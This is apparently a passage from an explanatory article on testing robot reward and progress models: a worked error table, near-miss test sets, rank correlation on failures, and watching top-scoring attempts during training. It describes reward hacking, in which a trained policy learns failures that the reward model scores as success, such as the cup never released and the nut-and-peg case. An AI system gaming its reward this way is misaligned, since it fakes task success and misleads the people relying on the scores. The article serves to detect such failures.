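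Suppose a test set has 100 attempts, 20 at each of the five levels, and only level 5 counts as success. Model P scores half of the 2s as 3 and half of the 3s as 2. Model Q does the same with the 4s and 5s. Each model is wrong by one level on 20 attempts.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Attempts scored 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Real successes among them | 20 | 10 |
| Attempts scored 3 or more | 60 | 60 |
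| Attempts among them that deserve 3 or more | 50 | 60 |

The two models would also have the same rank correlation over all 100 attempts. But if a team uses the scores to pick finished attempts, half of those it picks with Model Q are failures, while none of those it picks with Model P are. If the team only wants to discard attempts below level 3, Model Q is better.

Reinforcement learning can make Model Q's mistake much worse. Suppose the attempts that Model Q scores as 5 when the correct score is 4 are those in which the robot lowers the cup into the drawer and never lets go. A policy can learn to do that every time. Model Q would then give every attempt a 5, although none would succeed, and its average error would be 1.0 instead of 0.20. The error on stored videos covers only attempts made before training, and training replaces those with attempts that the reward model scores higher.

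### Tests that expose these failures

Near misses should have their own test set. A random sample of failures contains many easy cases, such as robots that never moved, so a low false positive rate on that sample can hide errors on near misses. For one task, Memmel and colleagues filmed a robot trying to press the enter key on a keyboard. In the failed attempt, the gripper came close to the key but didn't press it. Robometer gave that attempt and a successful one nearly the same score, and the five-level model scored the failure as a success. D&A told them apart because it followed the whole video, including a small change on the computer's screen. Thirty such near misses are enough to find a serious problem but not to rule one out. Even if a model rejects all 30, its true false positive rate could be close to 10 percent.

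A progress model also needs to rank failed attempts against each other. Suppose a test has 50 equally good successes and 50 failures that each got a different distance toward the goal. A model that separates successes from failures perfectly but orders the failures at random gets a Kendall's τ of 0.67 on all pairs with a correct order. It gets this score without having learned anything about partial success, and training on success labels could have produced the same result. Computing τ on the failures alone gives 0, which reveals the problem.

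High scores need checking during training as well as before it, because the share of failures among them depends on the policy. The detector in the earlier example gave about two thirds of its rewards to failures when the policy succeeded 5 percent of the time. At a success rate of 50 percent, it would give them only a tenth, provided the policy hasn't learned to produce the failures that the detector accepts. The only way to find out whether it has is to look at recent attempts. A person who watched 20 of the highest-scoring attempts after each round of training would have caught the nut-and-peg failure as soon as the reward began to rise.
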